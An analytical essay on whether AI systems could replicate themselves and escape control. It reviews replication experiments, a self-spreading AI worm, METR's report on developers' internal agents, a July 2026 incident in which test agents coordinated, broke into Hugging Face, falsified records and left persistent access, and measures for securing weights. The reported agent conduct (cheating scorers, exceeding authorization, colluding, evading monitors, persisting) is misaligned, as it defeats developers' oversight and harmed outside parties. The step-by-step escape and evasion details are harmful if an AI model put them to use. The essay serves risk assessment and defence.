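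Models have since become better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from an automated audit of general behaviour, not replication. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed what the model did, so readers can't correct for it. A model that recognises a test might hold back on a replication task, or go further than it otherwise would because nothing seems to be at stake.

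A poor harness is perhaps the most ordinary explanation for a low score, since it can make a capable model fail. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes with its own harness and at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness, although it could not run the two on exactly the same tasks. AISI raised a model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points through two weeks of work on the harness alone. Someone who had stolen a set of weights, or downloaded an open-weight model, could spend much longer improving the harness, so a low score does not set a firm limit on what the same weights could do.

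### Cheating and realism

Cheating can inflate scores. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded (with an error range of 13 to over 11,000 hours), and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

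Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested for cheating on hacking tasks did cheat, and that most would not admit it when asked.

For most purposes, testers should discard such runs, but the right choice is less clear in a test of replication. A model that reads the answer from a hidden file has not shown that it can do the task, but it has found a way around a barrier meant to stop it, which it would need to do often in an escape. Testers should probably score the run as a failure on that stage and report the workaround separately.

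More realistic tests would settle some of these doubts, but they carry their own risks. In a 2026 hacking test, AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time. Simulated banks and cloud providers will probably remain the norm for a while. Testers can still make the tests more realistic by having one agent carry out several stages in a single run, as Air and colleagues did in May 2026.

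## Has an AI completed the whole chain in a test?

Between March 2025 and October 2026, four research groups published tests in which AI agents set up a working copy of a model on another computer in a single run. None of the tests covered everything in AISI's tree. Each also gave the agent something it would have had to get for itself in a real escape, such as access to the target machine. The success rates mean little unless we know what the agent was given.

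### Copying when the agent already has access

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave their agents the most help. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, count a system as self-replicating if it creates a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it has access to. The agent therefore didn't have to break in to the second machine. It still had to log in, move its weights and harness there, get the model running and start the new agent, all without step-by-step instructions. Both were virtual machines on a single physical server.

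Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems, nearly all built on open-weight models. They avoided closed models because a copied agent would still depend on the developer's servers, which the developer could switch off. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 could replicate. The smallest of these had about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer. Success rose with size, from 10% at 14 billion weights to 70% at 123 billion. Some agents still succeeded in further experiments where the second machine lacked some of the necessary software, had a restricted network connection, or had too little disk space.

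Each system had only ten attempts. A system that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten about 35% of the time, so some of the other 21 systems may have been capable of it too. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The group's first paper, from December 2024, reported success rates of 50% for a Llama model and 90% for a Qwen model. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of that paper, found statistical gaps in it and answered "Yes and no" to whether the result should concern anyone.

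The Fudan results are puzzling because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on tasks related to replication and reported that the models could do only a few of the important ones. Pan and colleagues point out that neither company had published enough about its harness for outsiders to repeat the tests, so it is possible that a poor harness limited the models' performance. They also argue that their task covers the same abilities as the companies' tasks. But an end-to-end test can be less demanding than a set of component tests if it starts late in the chain and stops early. For example, an agent that starts with access to its target does not have to find a machine, pay for it or break into it.

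### Breaking in first

Palisade's experiments of May 2026 added the step of breaking into a server. In the main test, the agent had to take over a weakly protected server and leave a model running there that answered requests. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 29 of 36 runs (81%). GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33% of their runs. Qwen3.6-27B is an open-weight model with 27 billion weights that runs on a single data-centre processor.

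Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT copied those of a larger open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate how well open-weight models might do as they catch up, and the substitution doesn't matter for that purpose.

The tied scores of 33% are hard to compare. GPT-5.4 had to move and start a model of about 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6-27B moved only its own weights, which are smaller. The two also used different harnesses, and Qwen could hand the copying to a second agent.

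These rates all exclude runs in which the agent refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 15%. The remaining runs may also not be a fair sample, because the wording that persuaded an agent to take part could have affected how well the agent did the task.

Success rates rose sharply between model generations. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.5, released that November, in 16%. Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its runs and GPT-5.1 in all 85, but the later GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, as saying, "What is genuinely new is the trajectory."

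One model succeeded 2 times in 36 and another 29 times in 36, a difference very unlikely to be chance, so the rise is real. It is hard to extrapolate, though, because both families had low success rates for two releases and then jumped. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably do better on the same easy target.

### How 47 runs became nine

Palisade recorded how far each run got, which makes it possible to do the chain arithmetic on real data. Qwen3.5-122B attempted the first target 124 times and refused 77 times. The other 47 runs shrank as follows:

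| Step | Runs that completed it | Share of the runs that completed the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the task | 47 | – |
| Found the target application | 45 | 96% |
| Got log-in details | 34 | 76% |
| Logged in | 31 | 91% |
| Gained full control | 30 | 97% |
| Started a second agent to do the copying | 15 | 50% |
| Found the model's files | 12 | 80% |
| Copied the weights | 9 | 75% |
| Started inference | 9 | 100% |
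| Got an answer from the new copy | 9 | 100% |

Multiplying the percentages in the last column gives the overall success rate:

45/47 × 34/45 × 31/34 × 30/31 × 15/30 × 12/15 × 9/12 × 9/9 × 9/9 = 9/47 ≈ 19%

The product would equal the observed rate whatever happened in the runs, so the match is not evidence for the chain model. Each fraction's numerator is the next one's denominator, so multiplying them cancels everything except 9/47, which is the observed rate.

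The biggest loss came when the first agent had to start a second one, a step that replication does not require. Air and colleagues divided the work between two agents because the whole job would have overfilled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Claude and GPT worked as single agents, so they never faced this step. The steps in a test's chain, and the point where the chain appears to break, therefore depend partly on the harness. Air and colleagues report that failures after the second agent had started typically came from overfilled context windows or transfers that ran out of time. They distinguish these from limits of capability, but being unable to finish a long job within its context window would also limit an agent in a real escape.

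Every percentage in the table is conditional. For example, 75% of the 12 runs that reached the weight-copying step succeeded at it, with this model, harness and target. Those 12 may have been runs that were already going well.

Palisade's next experiment shows that such rates can carry over poorly to another target. The same model attacked a second target, starting from a machine that an earlier agent had set up. It gained full control in 107 of 114 runs (94%), compared with 64% on the first target, but those 107 runs produced only ten working copies. On the first target, 9 of the 30 runs that gained full control produced a working copy. At that 30% rate, the 107 runs would have produced about 32 copies.

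The success rate for copying the weights fell from 75% to 45%, and for starting inference from 100% to 64%, even though the model was the same and the copying task was nominally the same. One plausible reason is that the agent was now working on a machine in whatever state its predecessor had left it. A real escape would differ from these tests much more than one laboratory target differs from the next, so Palisade's percentages are a weak basis for estimating its likelihood.

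### The weakest step moved

The next table shows how three generations of Claude did on the same test. For each step, the middle rows show how many of the runs that reached it passed.

| Step | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained full control of the target | 36 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 36 |
| Copied the weights | 8 of 35 | 32 of 37 | 35 of 35 |
| Started inference | 4 of 8 | 26 of 32 | 34 of 35 |
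| Got an answer from the new copy | 2 of 4 | 6 of 26 | 29 of 34 |
| Whole run | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Opus 4 mostly failed at copying the weights. Opus 4.5 usually copied them but mostly failed at the end, when the new copy had to answer a request. Opus 4.6's lowest success rate at any step was 85%.

In the summer of 2025, a developer could have based a safety case on its best model's low success rate at copying a large set of weights to another machine. Judging by this test alone, that argument would have been sound for Opus 4, which could have completed the whole chain at most 23% of the time, but it would have held only until November.

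When a model often fails at one step, few runs reach the later steps, so the test also reveals little about them. Only four runs of Opus 4 reached the last step, and two succeeded. That was too few to estimate its success rate there or to predict that the last step would be the main obstacle for the next model. Once a model got past that obstacle, the overall success rate rose quickly. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 at the last step alone, it would have succeeded in about 60% of runs instead of 16%.

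In the GPT family, the weakest step was still starting inference. GPT-5 copied the weights in 20 runs but never started inference. GPT-5.1 started it once in 22 runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 29, which was still its lowest success rate for any step. All 12 copies then answered. The two model families, tested on the same target at about the same time, thus had different weak points, and a defence designed around one family's weak point would have worked poorly against the other.

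None of the three Claude models had trouble with the break-in, as one would expect when the target has a single simple flaw and no other defences. On a well-defended network, the break-in might be the step all three models do worst.

### Spreading through a network

A single extra copy on one machine is easy to delete. A population grows only if the copies can also copy themselves, and three of the four groups tested this ability in some form.

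Palisade tested the chain in stages, saving the state of a machine after a successful copy and starting from there against a new target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its runs at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Without the saved states, an agent with those success rates would get through all three about once in 900 attempts. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B got through three targets in a row, on rented machines spread over three continents. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes and needed no human help after the first instruction. The experimenters then stopped it. This demonstration proves that an AI can complete the chain, but a single success isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

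A larger test followed in June. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model. A worm is malicious software that spreads itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by patching the flaws they use. This worm chose its attack to suit each machine, and it sometimes used published security advisories to exploit flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

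The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The copies made further copies, for five generations on average and up to seven.

The worm had to find its own targets, which Palisade's agents did not, but it searched a closed network in which the researchers had given every machine a weakness. It also had more help from its harness. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, notes in his newsletter *Import AI 467* that the agent had ready-made tools for the copying steps. He reports success rates of about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying, or about 37% for all three. The 88% partly reflects how good the tools were.

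Retries are the most likely reason the worm reached 62% of machines despite that 37% success rate. When one copy failed against a machine, another could try later, and two independent attempts with a 37% chance each would succeed about 60% of the time. Retries also inflated the pass@10 scores on single stages, but here they are part of how a worm operates. Failed attempts had no consequences for the worm because nobody on the network was watching for them.

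Not all of the 20.4 copies contained a model, either. Machines with a powerful enough processor ran their own inference, and smaller devices sent their requests to one of those machines. Once infected, these smaller devices helped the worm reach other machines but could not have continued on their own.

Anthropic's test of spreading, published in October, used a smaller network. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers, cut off from the outside, to behave like Android devices and planted an AI worm on one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that only one of the open-weight models tested completed every step. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did so and reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻.

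GLM-5.2 installed a Llama model with eight billion weights. Like Claude, it did not copy itself. Since no smaller model in the study completed every step, a new copy running only on the Llama model would probably not have spread much further.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, sharply criticized this experiment in remarks that Nolan quotes. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told the agents to spread, and that access to the machines required no log-in.

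His first two complaints apply to almost any test that measures capability and not propensity. The missing log-in is more serious, because gaining the right to run code on a device is one of the study's own four steps. Saxton (2026) points out in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman treat their results as an upper bound for this reason, and quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". AI systems had done well at break-ins in other tests, but adding those results to this one means combining rates from different settings, and Palisade's second target showed the risk of doing so.

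### Cheap devices and the forecast for the end of 2026

The other Anthropic experiment involved no spreading. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a Gemma model with 26 billion weights among them, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

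People set up the television boxes, so that experiment is evidence that cheap hardware can run such a model, but not that an AI could install one there. The eight-machine test is some evidence that an AI could do the installing, because an agent did it, though on cloud computers that imitated cheap devices. No AI took over television boxes in either experiment.

华尔街见闻 also reports the researchers' estimate that two million such boxes, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined output equal to that of about 40 high-end data-centre processors. The article puts this output at 80,000 tokens a second, but at the speed measured on the 15 boxes it would be nearer 52,000. Criminals have already hijacked more than two million devices, mostly of this kind, in a single network called Kimwolf. Two million machines would be very hard to clean up, but an AI that controlled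 them all would have less computing power than a modest data centre.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. As of early December 2026, that deadline had not yet passed.

Palisade's results are more relevant. Qwen3.6-27B is under the 30-billion limit, and in May it broke into a server and copied itself there in a third of its runs. But Zhou and Freeman found in October that models of this size made mistakes when they had to combine the steps. Both findings can be right, because the tests differed. Palisade's agent had a server with a suitable processor and shared the job with a second agent, while Anthropic's had to cope with unfamiliar devices and get through eight of them. Whether small models can already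 replicate "end to end" depends heavily on where the tester sets the start and end of the chain.

The forecast date may be too early or too late. The forecast assumes steady progress, but Palisade's figures for Claude and GPT suggest that success on a long sequence of steps can stay close to zero for two releases and then jump. Success rates may also rise without a better model. When Anthropic's small models left notes for later copies, their success at setting up inference rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. Even if a small model matches GLM-5.2's result on schedule, that result came from a network where no machine required a log-in.

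### What the tests left out

| Test | What the researchers supplied | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Access to the second machine | 11 of 32 systems copied themselves |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | The address of a server with one simple flaw and a suitable processor | 81% with another model's weights; 33% with the agent's own |
| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | A closed network with planted weaknesses; helper tools for copying | Copies on 20.4 of 33 machines after a week, on average |
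| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | A closed network with no log-ins | All eight machines in four of five trials |

Every agent in these tests could already access the weights it worked with, so none had to steal them from a developer. The results therefore apply most directly to open-weight models and to closed models that have already leaked.

Palisade's target servers were also poorly defended. They lacked a real company's layers of defence and stored log-in details in places where real applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues reply that AI systems are getting better at break-ins anyway, and that their own contribution is the copying that follows. That is a reasonable description of their experiment, but it means the 81% is best read as the chance of finishing once the hard part of the break-in has been made easy.

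Finding suitable machines outside a test may be a bigger obstacle. A population grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average before somebody removes it. An agent that succeeds against a third of the suitable machines it finds therefore needs to find more than three in that time, and one that succeeds against 6% needs to find about 17. Nobody knows how hard it is to find even three, because none of the four groups had its agents look for suitable servers on the open internet. Cheap devices are far more common, but they run models much more slowly.

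The agents did not have to earn money, because the researchers owned or rented every machine. This may hardly matter for an AI that steals its computers, but it matters a great deal for METR's 2023 version of the chain, in which the AI has to pay for them. None of the four tests had an agent complete that version, so the evidence for it still consists of scores on component tasks.

Finally, nobody in these tests tried to find and remove every copy of the AI. Pan and colleagues reported successful runs in which they had instructed a system to avoid being shut down, but avoiding a single shutdown command is much easier than outlasting people who are searching for every copy. The worm had a week on a network without defenders. Guan and colleagues also chose not to give it the means to cover its tracks, because a worm that could hide would have been more useful to criminals. Their experiment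 therefore can't show how long a security team would take to notice such a worm, or how long it would survive after that.

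## Would an AI try to escape, and how far have real incidents gone?

The agents in the end-to-end tests copied models because researchers told them to. Those results measure capability, not propensity, which is whether an AI would try if nobody asked it to. When an AI acts on its own, its chance of escaping depends on both:

P(escape) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

A kill chain estimates only the probability that an escape attempt would succeed, so quoting its result as the overall risk of escape assumes that the AI is certain to try.

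Hutchins and colleagues were dealing with intruders who had already attacked, so they didn't need to ask whether anyone would try. With AI, there are other reasons to assume an attempt. Anyone who has a model's weights, whether stolen or published by the developer, can remove the model's refusals and tell it to spread. A model's propensity to try is also less stable than its capability, because a new prompt or more training can change it. A developer that relies on a model's good behaviour therefore has to keep measuring that propensity.

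Assuming that an AI will try to escape is a sensible precaution when judging security, but it treats a model that would never try like one that tries every day. Still, even a tiny propensity matters if a model runs often enough. If an AI tries to escape in one run out of a million and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, ten million runs a day would lead to ten attempts a day and a successful escape about every ten days.

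### Looking for unprompted attempts

AISI reported in December 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Its report covered models released up to October 2025, so the finding does not cover the models of 2026.

A search that finds no replication attempts may have missed rare ones. AISI's earlier search for sandbagging covered about 2,700 transcripts. A search of that size would have about a 5% chance of missing a model that tried to replicate once in 900 runs, and about a 76% chance of missing one that tried once in 10,000. These chances would be higher if the search didn't catch every attempt in the transcripts.

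Most test runs also give a model no reason to copy itself, but since 2024 several groups have tested models in scenarios where self-copying would serve a goal or stop a developer from replacing the model. An attempt in such a scenario shows that the model will try to copy itself under some conditions, but not how often it would try in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the goal, the threat and the ease of copying, and the rate may depend on all of them. A control condition helps identify the cause. If a model copied itself in 30% of runs when it faced replacement and in 28% when it didn't (invented figures), the threat would have had little effect.

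After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often agents attack computers unrelated to their task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) of the public ChatGPT instead of the sparser setup common in research.

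A rate from a stripped-down test is therefore a poor guide to the public product, as is the lower rate to a developer's research agents, which ran without those protections in July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) adds that agents were more likely to join in the misbehaviour the longer they worked, so short tests could understate how likely agents that run for days are to misbehave.

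### Agents inside the developers

A developer's own agents have the shortest route to a rogue deployment because they already work on the company's computers, often with an employee's permissions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. Means roughly correspond to capability and motive to propensity, while opportunity depends on the company's defences. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

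METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

The motive METR had in mind is quite mundane. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) explains that training rewards models for appearing to have solved a problem, and that extra computing power helps them do so. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. In another task, it was told to use a particular older model, but the account had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, looked online for a free model and used that instead. This is far from a rogue deployment, but it is a small case of an agent getting unapproved outside inference without any wish for freedom.

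For evidence on opportunity, METR could draw on David Rein's three weeks inside Anthropic, where he played the part of an evil Claude. He found that an agent might be able to start a small unmonitored deployment with enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. Copying the weights would be harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to them. Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses as Rein and others find them. Rein expected that a Claude that kept taking rogue actions would get caught within days, or weeks at most, and that the company could then undo most of what it had done.

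The agents were weakest at judgement. Rein listed 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that wouldn't, and the best internal models did barely better than guessing at telling them apart. They also made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide something. On the money stage, Wiblin reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000, internet access and four days to earn as much as it could, and made nothing in four runs.

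METR wrote that the models "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity, but Wiblin's summary drops that qualifier. A plan produced by a human playing the AI's part is also not evidence of an AI starting a deployment by itself.

METR discloses that any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether others took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to keep good relations with the companies. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report.

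All of these pressures would tend to make a report milder, so they give more reason to doubt its reassuring findings about robustness than its alarming ones. METR itself expected the reassuring findings to become outdated, because it thought the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

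On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one specific flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products so that it could measure the most the models could do. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

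OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied private data and code. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

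The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score their work. Many could already work out the flag without solving the task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues had an AI sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, though they did not have time to check those labels carefully. OpenAI's scorer actually never looked at how an agent had got its flag, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier.

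The agents' behavior hardly fits self-preservation. Several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own run, because the result might help others. One with a large remaining budget concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Yet agents that were about to finish passed their notes to others, who continued the project. A group of agents can keep an activity going even if none of its members tries to survive.

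The agents generally knew that they had gone beyond their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the main message board at the time joined in anyway. A few refused outright. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using login details it wasn't authorized to use. An agent's willingness, like its ability, can evidently vary from step to step, and a single number for propensity would hide that.

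Agents also changed what other agents were willing to do. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because the action it was considering might cause unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. Testing the first agent alone would have shown its hesitation but not its response to the other agent's message.

### Where the break-in falls on the chain

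AISI's four branches give a rough measure of how far the agents got:

| Stage | What happened between June and July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | OpenAI's public timeline has no entry for it |
| Replicating onto compute | Agents ran commands on outside machines; the timeline has no entry for a model running there |
| Obtaining resources | Agents got internet access, other people's log-in details and the use of outside machines |
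| Persistence | Agents created lasting accounts inside OpenAI and left keys that later agents used; Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |

The missing entry for weights does not mean the weights were out of reach. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached stored passwords and keys.

The agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, but they weren't running copies of their model there, so this fell short of a full escape in Sourbut's sense. They were still test runs that OpenAI had launched and could end. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including every important coordinator of the attack that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why. The attack then faded, and the remaining agents lost their access the next day. If the coordinators had been running on copies of the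 weights elsewhere, the end of a batch of tests at OpenAI would not have stopped them.

The stage that the agents most clearly reached was acquiring resources, which they did without buying anything. Agents in an unrelated training run had already done this on 26 May, when they used other people's exposed log-in details to put a small program of their own on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The program contained no model, so it gave the agents a foothold on an outside computer but was not a copy of an AI.

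Persistence is harder to score because the behaviour outlasted the agents. OpenAI took the compromised internal service offline on 5 July and rebuilt it, which erased the old messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July new agents had internet access and a new message board. OpenAI points out that the research model had trained during the weeks when earlier agents were leaving each other messages, and that the training had rewarded some of this behaviour. If that explanation is right, the behaviour was in the model's weights, so rebuilding the service could not remove it.

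Something similar happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different model in a separate test came across key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A defender who counted running copies of the first model would have missed this, because both the agents and the model were different.

### Why it took until 19 July

The agents went unnoticed despite early signs, not because they were especially good at hiding. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI began to trace the attack to its own agents only after another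 alert on 19 July.

OpenAI had systems that monitor models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI is judging its own monitoring in hindsight, but the estimate is believable because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing.

At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% falsified some entries, in what looked like small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. In the spring, METR had found it reassuring that agents could not keep a deployment going against people who were looking for it. The July incident provides little evidence on that point, given the agents' stated aim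 and because hardly anyone was looking.

Once OpenAI looked, it had the advantage that the models ran on its own machines. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models. But it took another six days, until 29 July, to find one more version still running on its own systems. This was a little-used research version, not a runaway copy.

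### Could something have stayed behind?

METR's definition of a rogue deployment doesn't fit the break-in neatly. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so it knew they were running and had permitted it, but it didn't know what they were doing.

The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel as writing that the public evidence is "totally consistent" with agents having set up persistent rogue deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July. He is right, but an undetected deployment would be consistent with almost any evidence. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew of and began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster. The outside investigation stopped at 13 July, so the public has mostly OpenAI's word for the days after that.

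OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its questions with the investigators. It could also redact any non-public information from the report, as the four companies could with METR's earlier one. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had far too much material to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have noticed any. Their remit also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

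Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has since given her own view in remarks quoted by Platformer. She says another jump of this size in traits like the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate them to try very hard to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. This is a forecast of what agents would be inclined to do, and no test result yet shows how likely such a jump is. But the July agents, which were only trying to pass a test, had already assembled much of what such a deployment would need inside OpenAI.

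## Can the weights be kept from leaving?

A developer can't keep its weights offline, because the machines that answer customers' requests need copies of them. Its security staff have to control who and what can access the files, which software can run on those machines, and how much data gets out.

### What protects the weights

Most people who work with a model never need its weights. A researcher can test a model by sending it text and reading the replies through an interface that has no function for copying files. Limiting the number of people and programs with direct access to the weights leaves a thief fewer useful accounts to take over. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires automatically. This is one of more than 100 new measures that support the protections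 in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4.

Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key. But a processor needs decrypted weights to run the model, so ordinary encryption protects them only in storage and in transit. Protecting them during use takes special hardware that shields data from the rest of the machine, an approach called confidential computing. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) reported that the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not yet ready for production.

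Developers also secure the computers around the weights. Anthropic lets employees' devices run only pre-approved software, and it lets only approved devices log in to systems that hold weights. It also rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved networks, so a stolen login is of little use on a thief's own computer.

All of these are good practice at any company with secrets to keep. A limit on how much data may leave the secure systems, which Anthropic calls an egress bandwidth control, is more specific to AI. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so the limit makes copying them slow, whereas a customer list or a password can be copied out in an instant. An attempt to exceed the limit also stands out. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief who had otherwise thoroughly compromised its systems would still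 find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's report introduced the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that people in the field now use to discuss weight security. Each level is defined by the attackers it should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Basic access controls and logs |
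| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person; interfaces that resist copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on output enforced by hardware; confidential computing; four layers |
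| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers; eight layers |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about higher levels. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. They also disagreed about how many people should be allowed to reach the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

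RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5 in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first revision of the requirements for that level and aims to keep data centres productive as well as secure.

A company can check whether it has installed the measures on RAND's lists, but it is harder to confirm that it has reached a given level on the scale, because the levels are defined by which attackers would fail to break in. A known theft can show that a company falls short of a level, but years without one are only weak evidence that it meets that level, since the best attackers may not have tried or may have succeeded unnoticed. RAND offers the lists as a starting point, not as a standard that a company can pass.

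RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. If another, less secure copy of the weights exists, protecting the first hardly matters. In fault-tree terms, the attacks are inputs to an OR gate. Any one of the 38 kinds RAND counted could be enough, so the defender has to block them all.

### Which levels have developers reached?

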